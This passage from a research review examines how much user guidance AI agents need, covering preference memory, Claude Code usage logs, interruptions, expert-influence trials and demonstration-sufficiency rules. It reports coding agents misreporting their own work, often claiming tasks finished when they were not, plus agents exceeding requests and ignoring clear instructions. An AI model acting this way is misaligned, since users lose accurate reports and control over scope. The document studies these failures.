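Mehri and colleagues, by contrast, found that their agent's notes worked about as well as giving it the user's preferences directly, and sometimes better. Their simulated users had only three preferences, which never changed, and clearly stated any that the agent ignored. Memory seems to work well when people give explicit corrections, but much less well when the agent has to interpret their reactions. Li and colleagues' 99% also overstates what a written profile could achieve, because they gave the agent only the preference that mattered at that moment, whereas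 an agent given a full profile would have to find the right one among all 28 settings.

An agent can also know a preference and still fail to act on it. For the five hardest settings, such as keeping replies short or hiding the agent's reasoning, only 60% of replies followed the setting well even after the agent had chosen it correctly. One agent chose to hide its reasoning but then added a section with three reasons for its answer.

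### When preferences change

A profile that was accurate when the user wrote it can be out of date a month later. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested agents that deal with this by asking questions before acting and learning from corrections afterwards. If an instruction is ambiguous and the agent's notes don't resolve it, the agent can ask one question. If it still does the wrong thing, the user corrects it and the agent updates its notes.

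Forty simulated users gave a household robot vague requests, such as asking it to bring their favourite drink. The agents first learned each user's preferences, then took a test without feedback. The researchers then reversed the preferences, let the agents learn again on the same tasks, and tested them again. The table shows success rates on both tests.

| What the agent could use | Original preferences | Changed preferences |
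|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Corrections afterwards | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

The agents that could ask questions made fewer mistakes at the start, because they didn't have to guess. But after the preferences changed, the agent that relied only on questions did worse than one with no memory. Its notes already seemed to show what the user wanted, so it rarely asked and kept making the same mistakes. For the agents that received corrections, errors dropped quickly as they repeated the tasks.

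In a shopping version, the agent with both kinds of feedback again did best, at 41.3% before the change and 70.3% after it. This time, the agent that only asked questions beat the agent without memory after the change, 56.0% to 27.0%. Stale notes probably did more harm in the household test because the researchers had reversed the old preferences there.

Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why corrections matter. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions in each task, and the right action switches once during the series, with the switch equally likely to happen at any point. If the instructions don't reveal the switch, an agent that doesn't learn from corrections gets at least about a quarter of the tasks wrong on average. An agent that starts with the right action and updates after its first mistake makes at most one mistake. This assumes that a single correction is enough,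 but in the household tests, even agents that had received corrections failed about three times in ten.

In Li and colleagues' four-month simulation, five of each user's preferences changed after something went wrong, such as the agent sending a message too early. Agents with the best memory system chose correctly both before and after a change in only 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% for agents without memory. But they were worse at keeping work and personal preferences apart, choosing correctly in both settings 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% without memory. Agents with the memory system often applied a preference from one setting to the other.

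Existing personal agents also have trouble updating their notes. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports that in 27% to 47% of cases, an agent called Hermes kept outdated values after the user had revised them. When Hermes and another agent, OpenJarvis, stored suggestions the user had never acknowledged, they recorded 86% to 100% of them as confirmed facts, so a user may have to correct preferences she never expressed.

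Telling the agent about a mistake may not be enough to fix its notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested agents that had saved misleading claims from earlier conversations. Taking a claim back in conversation reduced later failures from 36.3% to 33.6% with one agent. In a separate comparison with the same agent, two messages about editing the notes reduced failures from 35.3% to 29.9%. A strong instruction to be careful about what it saved, given before any damage was done, worked about as well.

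Deleting an outdated preference can cause problems too. In one case from *HabitusMem* (2026), the agent kept a withdrawn preference in memory but marked it as withdrawn, which let it recognise and avoid three rewordings of it. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a simulated user who stopped eating spicy food and pork. Over 20 tasks, a memory system that crossed out her old tastes and added new ones served her better than one that searched her old records. The search often returned outdated preferences or missed ones that still applied.

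## Records of how people use deployed agents

Studies with participants are usually short, and the researchers often choose the task. The companies that run agents have records of people doing their own work over many months. The most detailed records come from coding agents, especially Anthropic's Claude Code.

After each user prompt in a Claude Code session, the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or asks something, or until the user interrupts it. Researchers call this stretch of work a turn. By default, the user has to approve each action, but she can turn on automatic approval.

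### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

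Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is a huge reduction in guidance if we count decisions. Suppose a session has four turns with ten actions each, which is about typical. A user who approves every action makes 40 decisions, while one who interrupts 9% of turns steps in about once every three sessions. But the agent learns very little from most approvals. If it can expect a "yes" 98% of the time, each answer provides 0.14 bits of information on average, so all 40 provide less than 6 bits. The agent could easily learn more from a single interruption that explains how the codebase works.

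The comparison doesn't prove that experience changed people's behaviour. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step.

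The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. The longest turns grew much more. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Long turns can make people look less involved than they are. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis by a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, classes supervision as low when the user is active for at most 30% of a turn. This was true of 83% of the longest turns but only 9% of short ones. Much of that difference arises because two minutes of typing takes up most of a three-minute turn but very little of a 90-minute one. Some long turns also consisted largely of waiting, including one that lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

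### Who stops the work, and why

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. The table gives the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To give technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
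| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step herself | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The user could have prevented some of these stops by making her request clearer or supplying a password in the first prompt. But she couldn't have reported the result of a test that nobody had run yet, and she might not have thought about two possible approaches until the agent proposed them.

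Users changed the requirements in only 5% of interruptions. The table doesn't include users who changed their minds after seeing the finished result and wrote another prompt, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that people rarely discover what they want while the agent works. Users made at least 14% of interruptions because they had enough help or wanted to take over, not to correct anything.

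Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Anthropic, it also asked more often than users interrupted it, but independent data contradict this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%.

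The two studies may have counted different things. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarifying stop is a call to a special tool that shows the user a list of options. If they counted only such calls, they missed any questions the agent asked in an ordinary reply. Their users were also open-source developers, while Anthropic's data covered all interactive use of the product. It is unclear whether agents or users stop the work more often, and it will remain so until someone applies one definition to both sets of records.

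### Corrections after the agent has finished

Interruptions are only a small part of how users correct agents. Baumann and colleagues also found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken in about 46% of prompts in the Claude Code sessions. That is roughly ten times the share of turns that users interrupted.

The share was about the same whether the agent wrote all, some or none of the code that the developer finally saved to the project, so developers who left all the writing to the agent still corrected it regularly.

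Users often interrupted when the agent was about to carry out a plan. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent prepares a plan before it changes any files. The command to leave this mode made up 0.1% of the agent's actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Developers apparently read the plan and redirected the agent before it changed any code. The product encourages this by stopping at that point.

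*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked at what had gone wrong when users objected. It covered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public projects, 5,785 of them from an early version of Baumann and colleagues' collection. A language model found 16,118 episodes in which a developer's reply showed that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant.

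| Cause of the problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't follow a clear instruction | 36% |
| The log didn't reveal the cause | 27% |
| The instruction was vague or incomplete | 15% |
| The agent acted before it had looked at enough of the project | 11% |
| The agent went beyond the request | 9% |

Agents ignoring clear instructions caused more than twice as many problems as vague instructions did. In one session, the developer asked for a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration. More guidance at the start would not have helped much in such cases, since the agent already had the instruction it needed. The comparison is approximate because a model labeled the causes, and its labels matched those of human experts only 72% of the time.

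Agents rarely noticed these problems themselves. In 91% of the episodes where the logs showed a fix, the agent made it after the developer objected, and in 3% the agent made it without prompting. But the logs showed a fix in only 9% of episodes, and people are more likely to mention a failure than to confirm that something now works.

Tang and colleagues found that the number of such episodes per prompt fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of the decline may reflect a shift towards command-line agents, such as Claude Code. Command-line agents had 0.051 episodes per prompt, compared with 0.132 for agents built into code editors. In Baumann and colleagues' later data, the rate of interruptions stayed steady.

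Their data don't show corrections falling either. Tang and colleagues cite pushback of 41% in the April version of the collection and 46% in the September version. Over the same period, the share of the agents' code that developers kept rose from 44% to 59%. Developers may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, but the two versions are hard to compare because the collection also grew from 205 projects to 707 and included a wider mix of agents.

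### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined what people decide when they work with an agent, which counts of interventions don't show. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The model classified each decision as planning, such as what to build and when it is finished, or execution, such as which files to change and what code to write, and also by whether the user or Claude had made it.

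On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

People who knew more about their task got more work from each prompt. The model rated people's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never programmed can be an expert by this measure if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

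| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per prompt | 5 | 12 |
| Words Claude wrote per prompt | 600 | 3,200 |
| Verified success in sessions that ran into trouble | 4% | 15% |

Much of the difference in work per prompt comes from who the users are and what they ask for. Before adjusting for this, experts' prompts led to 140% more actions and more than 400% more words than novices' prompts. When Anthropic compared similar tasks and occupations in the same month and with the same family of models, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% more actions and 13% more words, which compounds to 41% and 63%.

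The table's success rates are already adjusted for similar differences. Across all sessions, novices reached verified success 15% of the time, while users at the middle of the scale or above reached it 28% to 33% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise added little.

The measures of expertise and success overlap, however. A session counted as a verified success only if the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user confirming that the result worked. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert and also makes success easier to verify. Someone whose session is going badly may sound less knowledgeable. At least partial success, a looser measure that doesn't require this evidence, was still more common among people with more expertise, at 91% to 92% compared with 77% for novices, but a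 model judged it from the same transcripts.

The findings resemble those in *Sharp Tools*, where developers who gave the agent expert knowledge of the code resolved more issues. The findings also suggest that users who send fewer prompts don't always give less guidance.

### Tasks finished without help

If agents need less guidance, they should finish more tasks without any. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents used by the company's researchers did so. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports large increases over seven months.

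| Time the task would take a person | Finished unaided in March | Finished unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The remaining tasks include both failures and successes that needed help, so an agent that finishes after a one-line hint counts the same as one that never finishes. The figures show that more tasks needed no guidance, but they don't measure how much guidance the others needed.

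In an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one intervention. A model judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with unclear outcomes.

The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable work for the agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to two fifths, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring was one of the uses that had grown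 notably by August, according to OpenAI's September report.

Anthropic saw a similar trend among its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People were unlikely to be simply giving up on supervision, since that should have lowered the success rate. But the intervention average apparently covers sessions of every difficulty, so a larger share of easy tasks could have lowered it. Claude also judged how difficult the tasks were and whether they had succeeded.

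Growing trust can also lead users to intervene less, whether or not the agent deserves it. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote virtually everything, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. But an automatic security checker also found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the projects' saved changes when the agent did virtually all the writing. The developers may have kept more of the code because they examined it less, not because it was better.

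Both companies also sell the agents they study, and outsiders can't inspect most of the records. The public collections avoid this problem but have other gaps. About 16% of Baumann and colleagues' sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. The collection can also miss sessions in which the developer abandoned the work, because the tool publishes logs only alongside saved code. Neither kind of record shows how long people spent reading the agent's output or how often they fixed something themselves without telling the agent.

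### Less guidance per task, but more tasks

There is fairly good evidence that agents need less guidance for a given task than they used to. OpenAI's unaided success rates, Anthropic's data on internal interventions and Tang and colleagues' count of problems all support this. A change in the mix of work could explain part of each trend, but only a large change could explain all of them, especially since success on Anthropic's hardest tasks also rose.

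Each person may still give as much guidance overall as before. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day in October, an elevenfold increase. After such an increase, interventions per hour of running time would have to fall by 91% for a researcher's total to stay the same. For over two thirds of the researchers, the busiest moment of the day involved four or more simultaneous agents on average, so someone who rarely interrupts any one agent could still be busy directing all of them.

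Users' guidance has also partly moved from approving steps to planning and redirecting. Experienced users approve fewer actions individually, people interrupt agents as they finish their plans, and users make most of the planning decisions. The evidence for a change over time is weaker than this suggests, because Anthropic reported the division of decisions as an average for the whole period, which doesn't show whether users made a larger or smaller share of the planning decisions in April than in October. But OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents wrote, even after use of the agents had grown for every type of research work.

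Outside coding, people also still check and revise what AI systems produce. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. On average, they followed up on about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater scientific expertise. This suggests that difficult work still needs guidance after the first answer, although the study covers a chatbot rather than an agent and doesn't track change over time.

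Much of the guidance in coding sessions is still neither planning nor a change of direction. When an agent ignores a clear instruction, the user has to repeat it. In one of Baumann and colleagues' sessions, a developer asked for an update to the README, the file that introduces a project. The agent started running installation commands instead, so the developer interrupted it and resent the request word for word.

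People who approve fewer steps also depend more on what the agent tells them afterwards. Tang and colleagues found that agents misreported their own work in 23% of the problem episodes, a share that grew over time. Usually, the agent claimed to have finished before it had. In another session from Baumann and colleagues' collection, the agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing it was still broken.

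## Whether the user's approval shows that enough guidance has been given

The business owner may correct the email agent less often only because she is checking it less, as with interruptions of coding agents. She may also have got used to the agent's way of sorting and now think of it as her own. A study that relied on her approval would count her as satisfied in both cases, whether or not the agent had learned what she wanted.

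### Can users tell whether an update helped?

When people correct an agent and it changes, they tend to assume it has improved. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well 280 online participants could judge such changes. Each participant trained an agent that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step.

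The training had five rounds, and each round worked like this:

1. The participant watched the agent play on one board and corrected the moves she disagreed with.
2. The system looked through a small set of ready-made policies and picked the one that agreed with the most corrections so far.
3. The participant watched the old and new policies play side by side and chose which to keep.

The ready-made policies valued the balls and the lava differently, so one that matched the corrections on a single board could do badly on others. In a control group that saw no side-by-side comparison and received every update automatically, 74% of updates raised the score on the board where the participant had made corrections, but only 65% raised the average over 18 boards.

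In step 3, one of the other groups saw the board they had just corrected, another saw a random board, and a third saw the board on which the two policies' scores differed most.

| Board shown | Right about harmful updates, judged over 18 boards | Right about helpful updates, judged on the corrected board |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected board | 42.0% | 89.8% |
| The board with the biggest difference | 72.7% | 77.7% |

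People who saw the corrected board again kept more than half of the harmful updates, which is worse than choosing at random, even though the researchers had told them beforehand that an update could make the agent worse. They were good at judging what had happened on that board, but that board was a poor guide to the others. A user who corrects an agent and then checks only whether that mistake is gone can likewise miss that the agent has become worse elsewhere.

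People's satisfaction didn't reveal the problem either. The groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, and people who saw the corrected board rated theirs highest for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

The researchers supplied the scoring rule, so the study tested whether people could recognise improvement by someone else's standard. They used the same rule to find the most revealing board, which a real agent couldn't do without already knowing what its user wants. But a real agent could look for cases where its old and new policies act differently. For example, if a correction about the bank's newsletter also moved 12 other messages, the email agent could show the business owner those 12.

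Users can also approve of a poor result because they never see a better one. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then negotiated with each other. The Decoder reports that people represented by Haiku, a weaker model, got worse prices than those represented by Opus, a stronger one, but the two groups gave their deals average fairness ratings of 4.06 and 4.05. Of 28 people who had used both models, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance.

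More guidance might not have improved those prices, since the agents differed in ability. But no one could have told from the users' ratings that something was wrong. OpenAI's labellers similarly missed a problem when they preferred the "smart copiers" to summaries written by people.

### When the agent changes the user's mind

An agent that discusses its work with the user can also change her standard for judging it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when experts work with agents, the agent does the calculations and the expert still makes the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

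KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report, describes a trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, spent about an hour analysing data with the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. They had to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending it.

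The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026) describes some of these decisions in *AI advice and expert judgment*. Participants could measure a farm's success by crop per hectare or by crop per dollar of operating costs. They could adjust for differences between farms or compare how much the farms changed over time. They also had to decide which farms to include.

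For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Participants didn't know this. Hidden instructions told the agent to make an honest case for its option, not to falsify data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option.

Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, but would have matched it about half the time if they had ignored the agent. The chance that a participant chose a given option was therefore 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it. This result would also occur if people followed the agent on 72% of decisions and decided independently on the other 28%, matching the agent by chance on half of those.

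The agent also influenced participants who had already taken a side. Its lean raised their chance of switching by 53 percentage points.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller direct effect, around 20 points, which could be due to chance. But the earlier decisions had already strongly influenced the recommendation. The four coin flips behind those decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%.

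Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

### Persuaded, or just going along?

The 77% and the 15% are alarming if people had stopped thinking for themselves, but one would expect the same results from people who had listened and agreed. Every option was defensible, so nobody made a mistake by following the agent. An analyst with no strong view who hears a good argument for one option has a reason to choose it, as she would if a colleague had made the argument. And a person who finds an argument convincing normally repeats it without saying where she heard it.

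The coin flips rule out the possibility that the agent and the analysts simply had similar opinions. As Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge, they can't show whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along, because the agent always argued for the option it favoured. A further trial could have some agents state a preference without giving reasons, and others argue equally well for both options. If people followed an unexplained preference nearly as often as one backed by arguments, the arguments probably had little effect.

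Either explanation makes guidance harder to measure, though. Two analysts who started with the same views could, because of a coin flip, each approve an analysis that the other's agent had argued against. Their approval therefore doesn't show that the agents had found out what the analysts wanted. An agent that argues well may also seem to need little guidance, since its user soon runs out of objections.

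Conversation doesn't always have this effect. In the study by Li, Tamkin and colleagues, GPT-4's questions didn't noticeably change people's judgments. This may be because GPT-4 made no recommendations, but the study also covered very different subjects.

The 86% is probably too high for many everyday tasks. The researchers chose close decisions, and the participants had no stake in an imaginary cooperative. Someone with firm views about her own mailbox should be harder to sway. The trial was also small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

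Some evidence from ordinary use suggests that users can approve of an exchange while losing independent judgment. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that users tended to view an exchange favourably even when it could undermine their judgment. The potential for severe harm of this kind was rare, at roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

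### Showing users the decisions they didn't make

A user can't object to a decision she doesn't know about. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and six adults. She checks the agent's steps, confirms the price on the website and approves the purchase. When the class arrives, she has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed all the children lived in the state.

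Asking about every such assumption in advance would take too many questions. The researchers, mostly from the University of Washington, tested an alternative in which the agent finishes the work and then shows what would have happened if it had made other choices. Their 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. Each looked at whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether larger groups of monkeys win more fights.

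For each question, participants gave their own estimate, reviewed what they believed was an AI's analysis, and then gave a new estimate. For one question, they saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result out of nine. For the other, they saw either all nine analyses or the three with the highest, middle and lowest results, with a chart of the choices behind each.

The researchers calculated the weight people gave the extreme result from how far they moved towards it. Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 7 has given that result a weight of 0.7. Seeing several analyses lowered the weight by 0.28 on average, and people's final estimates were closer to the middle of the nine results. People also spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing and reported a somewhat higher mental load. Showing nine analyses had no clear advantage over showing three, so a short selection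 may be enough.

People rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis, such as controlling for another factor. This may explain why approval is such a weak test of decisions the agent made without asking. The teacher checked everything she could see, but that didn't include the assumption about residency.

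When participants saw only one analysis, it was always an extreme one, so the study measured the problem at its worst. Human experts had worked out the alternatives in advance, while a real agent would have to find them itself and might miss the one that matters. An estimate near the middle of the nine may also differ from what a particular user would conclude from her own knowledge. One participant chose the analysis that best fitted what they already believed, and two worried that people could use such displays to pick whichever result they liked.

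In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, built Sidecar, a side panel that reads the agent's work as it happens, lists choices that the user's prompt left open, and suggests ideas worth exploring. The user can discuss these in the panel without interrupting the agent.

Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did one task with Sidecar and one without, either making short videos or building small web applications. The table gives median ratings on a seven-point scale.

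| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Noticed choices they hadn't asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Helping users notice choices the agent had made without asking was one of the panel's main purposes, but the difference on this measure wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.242). Six participants did say that the panel had helped them discover unwanted decisions during a run. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised that a different kind might be better, and stepped in before it was finished. Without Sidecar, the same participant had understood what the agent was doing only after seeing the result.

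Pu and colleagues didn't measure whether people deferred less to the agent or ended up with better work, so only Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues provide evidence that people deferred less. Both studies found that extra information takes effort to use. The amount of effort depends partly on which decisions the agent shows. A designer in the Sidecar study wasn't interested in the algorithm behind her application, but wanted to know where the agent got its spacing and fonts.

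### How an agent could decide that it knows enough

An agent could also estimate for itself whether it needs more guidance. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a rule for robots that learn from demonstrations. The user sets the largest loss she will accept and how sure the robot must be that it is below that level. The robot then repeats these steps:

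1. It keeps a probability distribution over the goals the user might have, and updates it after each demonstration. A goal becomes more probable if it makes the demonstrated actions look good.
2. It adopts the best policy for the most probable goal.
3. It draws a large sample of goals from the distribution and calculates what its policy would lose under each. A loss of 0 means the policy is as good as possible for that goal, and a loss of 1 means it is no better than acting at random.
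4. It finds a level that the loss stays below in, say, 95% of cases.
5. If this bound is below the user's limit, the robot stops asking. Otherwise it requests another demonstration.

A sample can be misleading, so the robot adds a safety margin in step 4. With 100 sampled goals, it would use roughly the second-worst loss instead of the sixth-worst.

The same rule can work with labels. Suppose the business owner receives 100 supplier invoices a week, 40 large and 60 small. The agent considers three possible goals: all invoices are urgent, only large ones are, or none are. It starts by treating the three as equally likely and assumes that the owner labels an invoice correctly 90% of the time. The loss here is the share of invoices the agent would misfile, and the owner will accept a loss of up to 10%.

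She labels a large invoice urgent, a small one not urgent, another large one urgent and another small one not urgent. For each label, the agent multiplies the probability of each goal by 0.9 if the label agrees with that goal and by 0.1 if it doesn't, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Labels so far | All urgent | Only large ones | None urgent | 95% bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
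| 2 | 9.1% | 81.8% | 9.1% | 60% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 89.0% | 1.1% | 60% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 97.6% | 1.2% | 0% |

After two labels, the agent's best guess is that only large invoices are urgent. But there is still a 9.1% chance that all invoices are urgent, in which case it would misfile the 60 small ones. Because 9.1% is more than the 5% it may ignore, the bound is 60% and the agent asks again. After four labels, the other two goals have a combined probability of 2.4%, which is below 5%, so the bound falls to zero and the agent stops.

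Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones. The first stops when several demonstrations in a row have left the policy unchanged. A user does something similar when she decides that an agent has learned because it no longer surprises her. This rule can fail because several similar demonstrations may teach the robot nothing new. The second rule holds out some demonstrations and stops when the policy agrees with them.

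Eleven people then taught simulated agents to cross a grid and drive on a road. They rated each final policy out of 5 without knowing which stopping rule had been used.

| Stopping rule | Grid: situations demonstrated | Grid: rating | Driving: situations demonstrated | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on loss | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Policy has stopped changing | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
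| Policy agrees with demonstrations set aside | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The bound on loss required much less guidance, and people rated the resulting policies at least as highly, though the differences in ratings weren't statistically significant. The rule also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from these people than it had in simulations, where a program gave demonstrations in random situations. Trinh and colleagues think this is because people chose more informative examples. In a separate simulation, letting the agent choose the situations reduced the number of demonstrations it needed by about 13%.

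These small numbers depend on the agent knowing roughly what kinds of goal to expect. On a set of simulated grids, an older method with a more general guarantee would have needed 180,451 demonstrations to meet the same limit on loss as in the study with people.

### When the agent has the wrong model of its user

The bound covers only the goals the agent has considered. Suppose the business owner cares about due dates, not amounts, and the urgent invoices among her 100 are the 25 large ones and 10 small ones due soon. Her first four labels could easily be the same as before, because most of the large invoices are due soon and most of the small ones aren't. The agent would again conclude that only large invoices are urgent and stop asking. Its bound would be zero misfiled invoices, but it would misfile 25 a week by marking 15 large ones as urgent when they can wait and missing the 10 small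 ones due soon.

More labels would make the agent even more confident. Suppose she goes on to label all 100 invoices correctly. Among the large ones, 25 labels favour the agent's rule over the idea that nothing is urgent, and 15 favour that idea over the rule. The agent treats each label as nine-to-one evidence, so the ten extra labels for its rule give odds of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. It treats the labels that don't fit as her mistakes.

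However, 25 of her 100 labels contradict the agent's rule, when it expected her to make about ten mistakes. An agent that checked for this mismatch could start looking for other features that might matter, such as the due date. Trinh and colleagues' rule contains no such check and assumes that the robot and its user describe the task with the same features. It handles ordinary mistakes better. In their simulations, the robot wrongly declared that it had seen enough less than 5% of the time, as long as fewer than about 20% of demonstrations were poor.

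The agent can also go wrong by treating the user's agreement as stronger evidence than it is. Suppose she wants one of two rules, and the agent thinks each is equally likely. It proposes one of them for a message, and she agrees. If it assumes she is right 90% of the time, two such agreements make it 99% sure of the rule.

But suppose she behaves like the analysts in the simple description of the trial, following the agent 72% of the time and using her own judgment otherwise. She agrees every time if the proposed rule is the one she wants, and 72% of the time if it isn't. Each agreement is therefore weak evidence, favoring the proposed rule by only 1 to 0.72. After two agreements, the agent should be 66% sure of the rule, and it would need nine to be 95% sure. It could learn much more from each answer by asking her where a message belongs before revealing its own choice.
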